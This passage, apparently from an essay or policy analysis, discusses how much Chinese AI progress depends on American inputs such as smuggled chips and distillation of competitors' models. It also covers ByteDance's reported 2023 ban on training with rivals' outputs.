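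tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest asking what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese ability into what the country produces with its own chips, people and data, and what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers. A lag in months can't separate these two sources, but a change in American behaviour might. If the American companies stopped improving their models, a follower that relied on copying would draw level and then slow down, while one with strong research of its own could go past them.

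Cutting off distillation would be a similar test. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cutoff would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies than for big technology firms, which have plenty of data from their own products.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may already have tried to develop AI without distilling competitors' models. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), its founder Zhang Yiming reportedly told researchers that year not to train on competitors' outputs, and accepted that progress would be slower. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distilling Claude, and several smaller Chinese companies that it has accused now have better models, as one would expect if distillation helps a good deal. But DeepSeek is one of the accused companies, and its few exchanges with Claude can hardly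 explain its lead. ByteDance also differs from these companies in many other ways. For example, it may have focused more on video, where its models are among the best in the world. Nobody outside the company can check how strictly its researchers followed the ban.
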